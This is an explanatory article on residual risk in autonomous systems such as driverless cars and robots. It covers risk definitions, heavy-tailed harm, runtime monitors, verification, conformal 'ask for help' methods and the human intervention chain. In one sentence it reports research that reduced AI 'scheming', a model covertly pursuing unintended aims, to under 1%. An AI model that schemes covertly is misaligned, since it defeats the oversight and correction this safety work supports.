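# Residual risk in safety-critical autonomous systems and how human intervention reduces rare catastrophic failures

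## What residual risk is and why its rare severe part matters

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a system after its makers and operators have applied their safety measures. The term comes from safety engineering and applies to anything from a power saw to a nuclear reactor. It matters especially for safety-critical autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions with little continuous human control and whose failure can kill people or do great damage. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft automation, the automatic shutdown systems of chemical plants, and AI agents that operate software.

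Engineers first protect a safety-critical autonomous system with measures that work without a person, such as a monitor that checks each planned action or a fallback that brings a vehicle to a stop. These measures never remove all the risk. The residual risk often includes a small chance of a catastrophic failure, and a common response is to give a person the means to block, correct or stop the system. How much that person can achieve depends on what the residual risk consists of, and how valuable their intervention appears depends on whether one looks at average harm or at the worst cases.

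### Definitions

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which is written for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner.

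For a driverless car, the probability in Guide 51's definition of risk would include how often people cross in front of it, how often it fails to detect them, and the possibility that somebody still avoids or limits the harm. A safety driver might do so by braking in time, so the definition already accounts for human intervention.

ISO/IEC then define residual risk as "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". Their examples of such measures include protective devices as well as training and supervision. The same vehicle can therefore have two residual risks, one that counts the supervising person as a measure and one that doesn't, and a figure is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which it is. The electrical standards body IEC (2013) similarly distinguishes in its vocabulary between the risk left after the designer's measures and the risk left after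 the user's.

NIST, the US standards agency, words the definition differently in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of that framework, defines residual risk as the risk remaining after "risk treatment", a phrase from ISO's general vocabulary of risk management. Treatment is broader than reduction. *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk as the possible responses. A company that insures its delivery robots has treated a risk by transferring part of the cost, but it has not reduced the risk in Guide 51's terms, because pedestrians are in as much danger as before.

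The same NIST chapter also describes residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which causes a problem if taken literally. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies Guide 51's terms to advanced AI and gives a useful example. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains is residual risk under Guide 51, but a strict reader of NIST's description could exclude it because the training has mitigated it. NIST probably did not mean that, since it defines residual risk as what remains after treatment. Guide 51's definition is therefore safer to use in calculations. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that residual risk is acceptable.

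### What the remaining risk consists of

Some residual risk comes from known hazards that the safety measures reduce but don't eliminate. For example, a working automatic emergency brake may only slow a car from 60 to 20 kilometres per hour before the car hits someone.

Another part of residual risk comes from failures of the safety measures themselves. An emergency brake may not act at all, or it may act when it should not. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examines the second case, in which the brake system mistakes something harmless for an obstacle, stops the car and causes a collision from behind. The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor, while ISO 21448 covers functions that are insufficient even though every part works, such as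 a camera that cannot cope with low sun. Some definitions of residual risk leave out failed measures. The IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk* entry includes a 2008 definition from oil and gas producers, under which residual risk is what remains when the barriers operate as intended. A plant could report a low residual risk under that definition even if its barriers seldom worked.

The rest of the residual risk comes from hazards that nobody identified. ISO's general risk vocabulary has a note that residual risk can contain unidentified risk. Guide 51's definition has no such note, though ISO/IEC warn in the guide that "safe" means only protected from recognized hazards.

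Analysts can calculate the contribution of partly reduced hazards and of failed measures directly, because they can describe the scenario and attach numbers to it. Suppose a driverless shuttle comes upon a stopped vehicle around a blind bend ten times a year. If its automatic brake fails to act in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters, that produces 0.01 collisions a year. If the brake acts too late in another 5 of every 1,000, that adds 0.05. The numbers may be poor, but each refers to something that an engineer can test or count. For a hazard that nobody has thought of, there is no encounter to count and no fraction to measure. (The same goes for a brake that fails for a reason nobody foresaw; that share belongs with the unidentified hazards.)

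This gap has long existed in probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method for nuclear plants and spacecraft, in which analysts list accident scenarios, estimate the risk of each and add up the results. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) reports that early in the Space Shuttle programme this method found only a small fraction of the risk that flights eventually revealed. The missing scenarios typically involved organisational problems or interactions between parts that had little connection in the design. In the Columbia accident, for example, foam from the external tank punctured the edge of a wing, and hot plasma entered through the hole during re-entry.

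*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that in nuclear power, too, studies of the accident record almost always find more risk than the scenario method does. Practitioners of the scenario method reply that it is sound, but that many analyses cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. Even if the method is sound, these narrower analyses leave out risks that matter to anyone relying on their estimates.

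Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to add a row called "other" to the list of scenarios and to ask what probability it deserves. One piece of evidence is always available, namely that nothing in that row has happened yet, or it would have a row of its own. Everett and Dezfuli go further and infer the unknown part from the total. If $P_T$ is the probability of failure from any cause and $P_K$ the probability from known causes, and if known and unknown causes are independent, then the probability from unknown causes is

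$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}.$$

With a known part of 0.1 and a total of 0.3, the unknown part is about 0.22, more than twice the risk from the listed scenarios. The total has to come from experience with similar systems. Launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a calculation that gives a new rocket one in 10,000 has almost certainly missed something. The estimate of the unknown part is only as reliable as the estimate of the total, and a new kind of autonomous system has few predecessors on which to base that total. Practical advice therefore tends to favour watching the system in use. The US nuclear regulator NRC recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action to address this incompleteness, and the methods that ISO 21448 recommends for unknown scenarios include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet testing.

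### What an average hides

TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives expected value as an often-used definition of risk. This is the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by its consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading because it can treat a likely small loss and an unlikely enormous one as equal. They defined risk as the whole curve relating probability to consequence, which the mean alone does not fully describe.

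An exceedance curve plots how often harm of at least a given size occurs against that size. To draw one, the analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. In an example from TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a bridge has a 75% chance of no loss, a 10% chance of losing 50,000 and a 3% chance of losing 300,000, with two worse scenarios that together have a probability of 12%. The chance of losing at least 300,000 is therefore 15%, and the chance of losing at least 50,000 is 25%. The tail is the far right of the curve, where losses are very large and probabilities very small.

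Now take two imaginary systems. The steady one causes one death every year. The other, the rare-disaster system, has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of causing 1,000 deaths, and otherwise harms nobody. Both have an expected toll of one death a year:

$$1 \times 1 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1.$$

Their exceedance curves have very different shapes. The steady system's curve is at 100% up to one death and drops to zero beyond that. The rare-disaster system's curve stays at 0.1% up to 1,000 deaths. The mean is the area under the curve, so both systems have a mean of one death despite their different shapes.

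Conditional value at risk shows the difference in a single number. It is the average of the worst outcomes, where the analyst chooses what share of outcomes counts as the worst. If that share is 1%, the worst of 1,000 typical years of the rare-disaster system are ten years, one with 1,000 deaths and nine with none, for an average of 100 deaths per year. The steady system's worst years are like all its other years, so its average over the worst 1% is the same as its average over all years.

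| Years included in the average | Steady system | Rare-disaster system |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 1 death | 1 death |
| Worst 10% | 1 death | 10 deaths |
| Worst 1% | 1 death | 100 deaths |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 death | 1,000 deaths |

An analyst who reports only one row of the table can make the rare-disaster system look mild or appalling, depending on the share chosen. This measure is still better than a simple percentile, because the rare-disaster system's 99th-percentile yearly toll is zero, which leaves out the disasters.

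Even if every death counts the same, the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones matters when there is only one system, or when all the copies can fail together, because there are then too few separate trials to average over. Someone who ran thousands of these systems independently of one another would see about the same yearly total from either kind, and could reasonably go by the mean. A thousand deaths at once can also overwhelm hospitals and emergency services, while the same number spread over a thousand years would not. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous robots, argues that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while people may tolerate a fairly frequent failure if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair.

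The rare-disaster system has about a 90% chance of running for a century without a death ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$). If it did, its record would look better than the steady system's for that whole time.

### Heavy tails

Unlike the rare-disaster system, many real kinds of harm have no known worst case. Their size follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of an event falls so slowly as its size increases that a few huge events make up much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so adding one person to a group of a thousand barely changes the average, however tall that person is.

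Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities between 1946 and 2014 and expressed the damage from each in dollars, including a value for lives lost. For accidents after 1980 that cost at least 20 million dollars, they found that the damage fits a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that damage $X$ exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{u}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

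where $u$ is the smallest damage under consideration and $\alpha$ sets how fast the tail thins out. Their estimate of $\alpha$ was about 0.55. At that value an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds nearly three times as much expected damage as the step below it, and the sum never settles. Mathematically, the mean is infinite whenever $\alpha$ is 1 or less.

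Real damage has some ceiling, so the infinity isn't literal. In practice, it means that the largest event so far dominates the record and that a larger one may still come. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the dataset. The average for the other 173 accidents is about two-fifths of the average with Fukushima included. Past averages of heavy-tailed harm are usually too low, because most records are too short to contain the events that matter most.

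The same data suggest that safety efforts can reduce the damage from typical accidents without reducing the damage from the most extreme ones. Among accidents above the $20 million threshold, median damage fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, and the number of accidents per reactor also fell over the decades. But the tail of the damage distribution became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues link the change to the industry's response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and cite the common observation that better control of complex systems suppresses small events but often leads to more or larger extreme ones. The evidence for cause and effect is thin, because the comparison uses 44 accidents before 1980 and 59 after, and fuller reporting of small accidents could explain part of the fall in the median. Still, the pattern gives reason to worry about judging safety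 measures by typical accidents.

A safety measure can greatly reduce average deaths while barely reducing deaths in the worst years, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars kills 50 people a year in ordinary collisions, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty software update reaches every car at once and kills 1,000 more. The expected toll is 51 deaths a year. Better brakes that halve the ordinary deaths would cut it to 26, but the average toll in the worst 0.1% of years would only fall from 1,050 to 1,025. If the operator instead released each update to a tenth of the fleet first, so that a faulty one killed at most 100 people, the expected toll would only fall from 51 to 50.1, but the toll in the worst years would fall from 1,050 to 150. A regulator who tracked only average deaths per year would reward the brakes and see almost no benefit from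 the staged updates.

*When and How Severely* (2026) examines AI models that plan a car's path from sensor data, and sorts their failures under sensor noise into six bands of severity. Two disturbances can produce the same average error in the planned path but carry different risks if one causes mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones. The paper's acceptance rule therefore sets separate limits on the noise in each driving scenario and on the share of failures in the two worst bands.

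## What automatic safety measures leave behind

Algorithmic safety measures, which work without a person, depend on assumptions, such as that the sensors have detected the obstacle ahead. Most of the failures they don't prevent occur when an assumption is false. Four widely studied measures for vehicles and robots are runtime monitors with a fallback, verified limits on actions, statistical bounds on total risk, and systems that ask for help when they are uncertain.

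### Runtime monitors with a fallback

A runtime monitor checks what a system is about to do and triggers a fallback, such as emergency braking, if the check fails. In a driverless car, it compares the planned path with a world model, the software's estimate of where other road users are and how they will move. The simplest monitors use the same world model as the planner. They can catch a bad plan, but if a pedestrian is missing from the world model, they will approve a path that would hit that pedestrian.

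Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, propose putting several complete driving systems, or channels, in one car. Each channel has its own world model and planner, and a program called the arbiter tests every planned path against every world model. The arbiter uses the preferred channel as long as its path is safe, and otherwise switches to another channel with a safe path. If no channel has a safe path, the arbiter starts emergency braking at or just before the last safe moment, the latest time an intervention can still prevent the harm.

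The car can calculate this moment. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it can travel another 35 metres first, and the last safe moment is 1.75 seconds away. The Safety Shell does this more generally. It predicts the risk at each future time $\tau$ by multiplying the probability of each adverse event by its severity, and then finds the latest time $\theta$ at which a switch to braking would still keep the risk below a threshold $R_{\max}$:

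$$t_L = \max\{\theta < t_U : R_i^{\theta}(\tau) < R_{\max} \text{ for every world model } i \text{ and every } \tau\}.$$

Here $t_U$ is the time at which the planned path itself first becomes too risky, and $R_i^{\theta}(\tau)$ is the risk that world model $i$ predicts if the car follows its plan until $\theta$ and then brakes.

The result is accurate only if its inputs are. If a wet road halves the available braking, the car in the example needs 50 metres to stop, and the monitor must act within 0.5 seconds. A monitor that still assumed a dry road would act 1.25 seconds too late.

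In one simulated test, the first channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second correctly placed the pedestrian at the road's edge. According to the second channel's world model, the first channel's path would become too risky in 1.8 seconds, and the last safe moment was 1.6 seconds away. The arbiter waited because it was set to switch only when 1.5 seconds or less remained, which gives a channel time to correct a brief error. A tenth of a second later the error was still there, so the arbiter switched to the second channel, and the car continued safely without emergency braking.

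Hanselaar and colleagues also tested what happens when two channels have the same error. The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision.

| Error | Two channels, one affected | Two channels, both affected | Three channels, two affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of another car's movement | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Missed road user | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Road user in the wrong place | 0% | 100% | 0% |
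| Dangerous path despite a correct world model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor still caught dangerous paths when both planners failed, because the world models were correct. When both world models had the same error, the system had no way to detect it. The third channel prevented every collision, but only because the simulation left that channel unaffected. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method to measure how different real channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap.

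Risk estimates can have the same problem. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates a vehicle's risk while it drives by multiplying the frequency of a threat by the probability that each barrier against it fails. Two barriers that each fail once in 100 threats would then both fail once in 10,000. This is correct only if the barriers fail independently. ReSonAte adjusts the probabilities for known conditions such as rain or a radar fault, which accounts for some shared causes of failure. A shared cause that nobody has modelled could still raise the true rate to nearly 1 in 100.

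### When stopping is not safe

When an autonomous system cannot continue safely, its fallback normally brings it to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, without human help. Stopping is impossible for an aircraft in flight and can leave a car somewhere dangerous. Hanselaar and colleagues give the fast lane of a motorway and a railway crossing as examples. A car on a crossing should clear the tracks before stopping, which requires some of the same perception and planning that may just have failed.

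Unnecessary braking is also dangerous. When one channel in the simulations detected a pedestrian who did not exist, a simpler monitor braked at 8 metres per second squared, as hard as in a real emergency, while the Safety Shell barely slowed down. Waiting until close to the last safe moment avoids many such false stops but leaves less room for error if the danger is real.

On a crowded street, the arbiter may find no movement safe enough and keep the car stopped. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest that a remote operator could then help judge whether the reported obstacles are real. A stop that is harmless for one car can become a hazard when many cars stop at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

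### Verified limits on actions

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property in every case a model allows. The engineer supplies a model of the system and its surroundings, along with a rule such as a minimum following distance. If the proof succeeds, no sequence of events in the model can lead to a collision while the system obeys the rule.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The one behind reacts within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared or harder, and the one in front never brakes harder than 8. The car behind needs at most 43.3 metres to stop, and the car in front needs at least 25, so a gap of 18.3 metres is always enough. But if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops in 5 metres, the car behind may need a gap of 38.3 metres. The proof that 18.3 metres is enough is still correct, but it assumes that the front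 car never slows down this quickly.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of distance rules, assures safety if all vehicles follow it. Hanselaar and colleagues think it unlikely that all vehicles will do so on roads shared with human drivers. They also point out that a certifiably safe path is safe only with respect to the objects the car has observed. If the car detects an object very late, there may be no safe path left.

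*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifying a complex AI model in a complex environment takes enormous computation. Engineers can simplify the problem with a cautious model that covers more than could really happen, but the system may then have to treat many harmless situations as dangerous. Better proof tools could reduce the computation needed, but they would not show whether the model of the road is complete.

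Some recent work therefore gives up certainty. A control barrier function measures a system's margin from danger, and the controller allows only actions that keep the margin from falling below zero. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) gives such limits a probabilistic guarantee based on calibration data, meaning recorded cases with known outcomes. For the guarantee to fail in at most a share $\delta$ of cases, with confidence $1-\beta$, the number of calibration cases $N$ must satisfy

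$$N > \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2\delta^2}.$$

Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails in at most 1% of cases takes about 23,000 test cases, and showing that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 230 million. Sharper statistical methods need far fewer, but the number still rises steeply as failures become rarer.

### Statistical bounds on total risk

He et al. propose proving that a system's overall failure rate is below a chosen threshold, instead of proving that it never fails. One threshold they cite is $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour for aircraft. They sort protection into three levels. At the model level, developers train or design the AI to avoid danger. At the physical level, external limits prevent unsafe actions. At the system level, developers must find and count the failures that get past both. He et al. define residual risk as the expected failure rate across all scenarios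 the system will meet, weighted by how often each occurs.

Their proposal is a roadmap, and it combines proof with testing. Engineers first verify a region of ordinary scenarios in which the system cannot fail. They then sample scenarios outside that region in simulation and add allowances for three errors:

$$\hat{r} + e_{\text{sampling}} + e_{\text{system}} + e_{\text{environment}} < \theta.$$

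The first term is the failure rate in the tests, and $\theta$ is the threshold. The sampling error exists because the tests cover only some of the possible scenarios. The other two errors measure how far the simulated system and environment differ from the real ones.

For example, if the tests show 1 failure per million scenarios, and the sampling error and two modelling errors are 0.5, 1 and 3 per million, the developer can claim a rate below 5.5 per million. Further simulation could remove at most the 0.5 sampling error. He and colleagues prove that verifying more ordinary scenarios also reduces the sampling error but leaves the two modelling errors unchanged, because scenarios without failures never contributed to them.

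The danger therefore comes from scenarios that the simulator produces too rarely or not at all. He and colleagues suggest estimating the modelling errors by comparing simulation with real data, but real data contain few examples of these scenarios. Developers also have to repeat the proof after every software update, because one update can greatly change the system's behaviour.

Even with a perfect simulator, showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If $N$ independent tests all pass, the confidence that the failure rate is below $\varepsilon$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Reaching 99% confidence in the aircraft threshold requires about 4.6 billion simulated flight hours without a failure, though more efficient sampling can reduce that number. The simplest version of the method also counts every failure as 1, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a crash that kills twenty people. The general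 version accounts for severity, but it still yields an expected value, which can hide a heavy tail.

### Systems that ask for help

A system can also hand a decision to a person when it is uncertain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced a well-known early version, KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may find a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score, and KnowNo discards the low-scoring options. If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

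The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability. The researchers collected 400 example situations, labelled the correct step in each and recorded the model's confidence in it. If that confidence was at least 20% in 85% of the examples, a robot that keeps every option scoring 20% or more will keep the correct one about 85% of the time. The method also adds a small correction for the limited number of examples. It works even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but a worse model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often.

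The robot is guaranteed to complete at least the target share of tasks if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, the text given to the model mentions every relevant object, the robot can carry out the chosen step, and the person answers correctly. In a test with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, the target was 75%. The robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials.

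Automatic safety measures miss mistakes that the model makes confidently. If the model wrongly gives the metal bowl 90% and the plastic bowl 4%, only the metal bowl remains as an option, and the robot doesn't ask for help. With 400 examples, the lowest permitted failure rate the basic method can support is also limited to 1 in 401, far above the rates that safety-critical systems need. To go lower, it must keep every option, which makes the robot ask for help every time.

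Later work studied robots that control their movements directly instead of choosing between a few options. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a detector to recognise from a robot model's uncertainty when it needed help, and compared it with a conformal method. In familiar kitchen tasks, the detector caught 78% of the steps at which an expert had judged that the robot needed help. When the researchers moved objects or introduced new ones, it caught 43%. The conformal method fell only from 82% to 75%, but more than half of its requests for help were unnecessary in both settings, and its guarantee no longer applied after the changes. The detector did much better when judged by whole attempts, and still flagged 91% of failed attempts after the changes, but an alarm somewhere in a failed attempt may come too late to prevent the failure.

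*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking for help by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed. This accounts for small errors that build up over many steps, which a guarantee for each separate step can miss. The method does not address objects that the system never detected. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that some conformal guarantees for object detection cover only the objects that the detector found, so a pedestrian missed in fog does not count against them.

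### Why an average guarantee can fail in rare situations

Most of these statistical guarantees hold on average over all situations. Suppose a monitor is guaranteed to be correct in 99% of situations, and low sun at a pedestrian crossing makes up 0.5% of them. The monitor could be wrong in every one of those low-sun situations and still meet its guarantee, as long as it is correct in about 99.5% of the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

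Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 95% in every individual situation. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the known result that, when situations vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee must give trivial answers. A safety monitor would have to raise the alarm almost every time, because no finite set of data can rule out that a new situation behaves differently from everything around it.

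Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement of 95% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A developer can meet it by requiring 99.5% overall, since even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method valid for all kinds of data can do essentially better. For groups as rare as 1 in 10,000, the overall requirement rises to 99.9995%, and a robot held to it would ask for help almost constantly.

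Developers can do better for conditions they choose in advance, such as rain or night driving, by calibrating for each one separately. This requires enough examples of each condition, and developers have no examples set aside for a situation nobody thought of. Another approach gives more weight to past examples that resemble the present situation. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this approach to driving. The weighting may work better in practice, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

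### The long tail

In supervised road tests that Hanselaar and colleagues cite, faults caused only 14% of the disengagements studied, in which automated driving ended and the test driver took over. Another 69% occurred because functions that worked as built could not cope with the situation. ISO 21448 calls the circumstances that expose such weaknesses triggering conditions. Its method is to find and address unknown triggering conditions step by step until few enough remain. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "few enough". They expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system, especially conditions that involve interactions between the system and its surroundings.

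Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that edge cases will dominate the remaining risk. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common in the world. Each rare situation is unlikely, but there are so many of them that their combined risk is large. He compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a sample of a million tickets. The grand prize matters most, but its odds are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample would almost certainly not include it.

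Many edge cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign may be about to cross the road, so the car should stop, wait and then go. A construction worker holding a similar sign on a loose pole is controlling traffic, and the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. A driving system can train on plenty of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning to tell these two situations apart.

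Developers reply that the remaining risk keeps shrinking. When one car meets an unusual situation, engineers can use the recording to retrain the software for the whole fleet, and they can vary the situation thousands of times in simulation. Research by He and colleagues makes the case for this approach. Simulators can produce dangerous scenarios far more often than they really occur, correct the statistics for the difference and feed the failures back into training, so that the provable risk threshold falls step by step. Developers can also point to crash records such as Waymo's, since a car can be safer than a human driver without mastering every rare situation.

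How much risk a fleet can remove by fixing the dangerous situations it meets depends on how rare the remaining ones are. If there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and the fleet meets each on average once per billion miles, it meets one of them about every 100,000 miles. After 100 million miles it has met about 10% of the kinds, and after 3 billion miles about 95%. If each encounter leads to a perfect fix, almost all the risk eventually disappears. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each ten times rarer, the total risk at the start is the same, but after 3 billion miles the fleet has met only about 26% of them.

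Fleet learning does better than this if one lesson also covers similar situations, and worse if retraining fails or the world keeps changing. Koopman doubts that retraining is reliable, and cites a 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He thinks generated training data will help with some unusual combinations but probably won't be enough. The developers' case is strongest for situations that recur often enough to collect and test, and much weaker for the rarest ones, which the fleet and the simulator's builders may never have encountered.

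Koopman accepts that companies only have to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, not all of them. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Until then, he expects robotaxis to depend on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to a car's requests for help without steering or braking it. But machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may not signal for help when it most needs it.

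## How an intervention keeps a failure from becoming a catastrophe

When a failing system does not request intervention, someone must notice the failure, understand what is going wrong, choose an action that will help, and carry it out before it is too late to prevent harm. A mistake or delay at any of these steps can allow the harm to occur.

### The intervention chain

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses similar steps in IDHEAS-ECA (2022), its method for estimating how often people make errors in nuclear plants and other engineered systems. The method divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making and action, plus coordination between teams when more than one is involved. The task counts as failed if people fail at any of these.

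Operators can notice a problem long before they understand it. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators reacted within seconds, but they took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed when it should have been open. They took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. One of the indicator lights had failed, and a repair tag covered the other.

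A short formula gives the effect of the whole chain. Let the failure rate be the number of failures per year that would end in catastrophe if nobody stepped in, and let $C$ be the catch probability, the probability that a person prevents the harm once the system has failed. Then

$$\text{catastrophe rate} = \text{failure rate} \times (1 - C), \qquad C = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{understand}} \times p_{\text{choose}} \times p_{\text{act}}.$$

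Each probability is conditional, meaning that it applies only to cases in which the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a supervisor notices 90% of dangerous failures, understands 90% of those, chooses the right action in 95% of the cases understood, and then acts in time in 80%. The catch probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.8 \approx 0.62.$$

Of 100 failures, 38 still end in catastrophe, so the supervisor reduces the rate of catastrophe only 2.6-fold. The weakest step is acting in time. If the supervisor always did so, the catch probability would rise to 0.77 and the reduction to 4.3-fold. A tenfold reduction requires a success probability of about 0.974 at every step, and a hundredfold reduction requires about 0.9975.

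The catch probability is also an average over all dangerous failures. It can be much lower for the worst of them, especially if people and machines tend to fail in the same situations.

### The race against time

All the steps of an intervention must fit into the same few seconds or minutes, so a supervisor who is slow to notice a failure has less time left to act. The time available runs from the first sign that a person could notice until the last safe moment, and the time needed runs from the same sign until the person has completed the action. The intervention can succeed only if the time needed is no longer than the time available. Both times vary from one failure to the next.

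The NRC method separates errors from lateness. $P_c$ is the probability that a person gets one of the steps wrong, and $P_t$ is the probability that the time needed exceeds the time available. The overall probability of failure is

$$1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t).$$

In the supervisor example, the first three steps give $P_c = 0.23$. If the last step can fail only by being late, $P_t = 0.2$. The overall probability of failure is then 0.38, as before.

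To see what happens when time runs short, suppose the time the supervisor needs is normally distributed, with a mean of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. These numbers are only illustrative, as is the assumption that haste does not cause more errors at the other steps.

| Time available | Chance of acting in time | Catch probability | Reduction in catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 99.9% | 0.77 | 4.3-fold |
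| 10 seconds | 98% | 0.75 | 4.0-fold |
| 8 seconds | 84% | 0.65 | 2.8-fold |
| 6 seconds | 50% | 0.38 | 1.6-fold |
| 4 seconds | 16% | 0.12 | 1.1-fold |
| 2 seconds | 2% | 0.02 | almost none |

Giving the supervisor more than 10 seconds makes little difference, because most of the remaining catastrophes come from mistakes. When the time drops from 8 seconds to 4, the supervisor goes from preventing most catastrophes to preventing about one in eight.

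The driverless car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a pedestrian 60 metres ahead has 1.75 seconds until the last safe moment to brake. This supervisor would brake in time in fewer than 2% of such cases. At half the speed, the car needs only 6.25 metres to stop, so the last safe moment is 5.4 seconds away and the supervisor would brake in time in 38% of cases. Designers can therefore make timely intervention more likely without changing anything about the person, by slowing the system down or making its warnings earlier.

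The calculation so far treats the time available as known. An NRC example about a confined space does the same, setting a normal distribution of the time needed against a fixed 60 seconds. Suh (2021) argues that a single best estimate is not good enough for severe nuclear accidents, because analysts are unsure how the accident itself will develop. If both times follow independent normal distributions, with means $\mu_n$ and $\mu_a$ and standard deviations $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma_a$ for the time needed and the time available, then

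$$P_t = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_n - \mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_a^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With exactly 10 seconds available, the supervisor is too late in 2.3% of cases. If the time available is 10 seconds only on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, that rises to 7.9%.

Both distributions are hard to estimate. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) reports on a workshop in which six specialists discussed methods for estimating them and the pitfalls involved, but did not produce numbers.

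### Five roles for a person

The formula for the catastrophe rate counts each catastrophe as either prevented or not. But many kinds of harm grow for as long as the failure continues, so even a late intervention can prevent much of the harm. A person's role determines whether they mainly make harm less frequent or less severe.

| Role | When the person acts | Effect on how often harm occurs | Effect on the size of the harm |
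|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Before each action | Lowers it | Limits it to one approved action at a time |
| Continuous supervision | While the system is acting | Lowers it if there is enough time | Limits it by ending the failure early |
| Help on request | When the system asks | Lowers it for problems the system recognises | Little |
| Emergency stop | Usually once something has visibly gone wrong | Little, unless the sign comes before the harm | Caps it |
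| Withdrawal of a whole fleet | After one or more incidents | Prevents repetitions | Caps the total across all copies |

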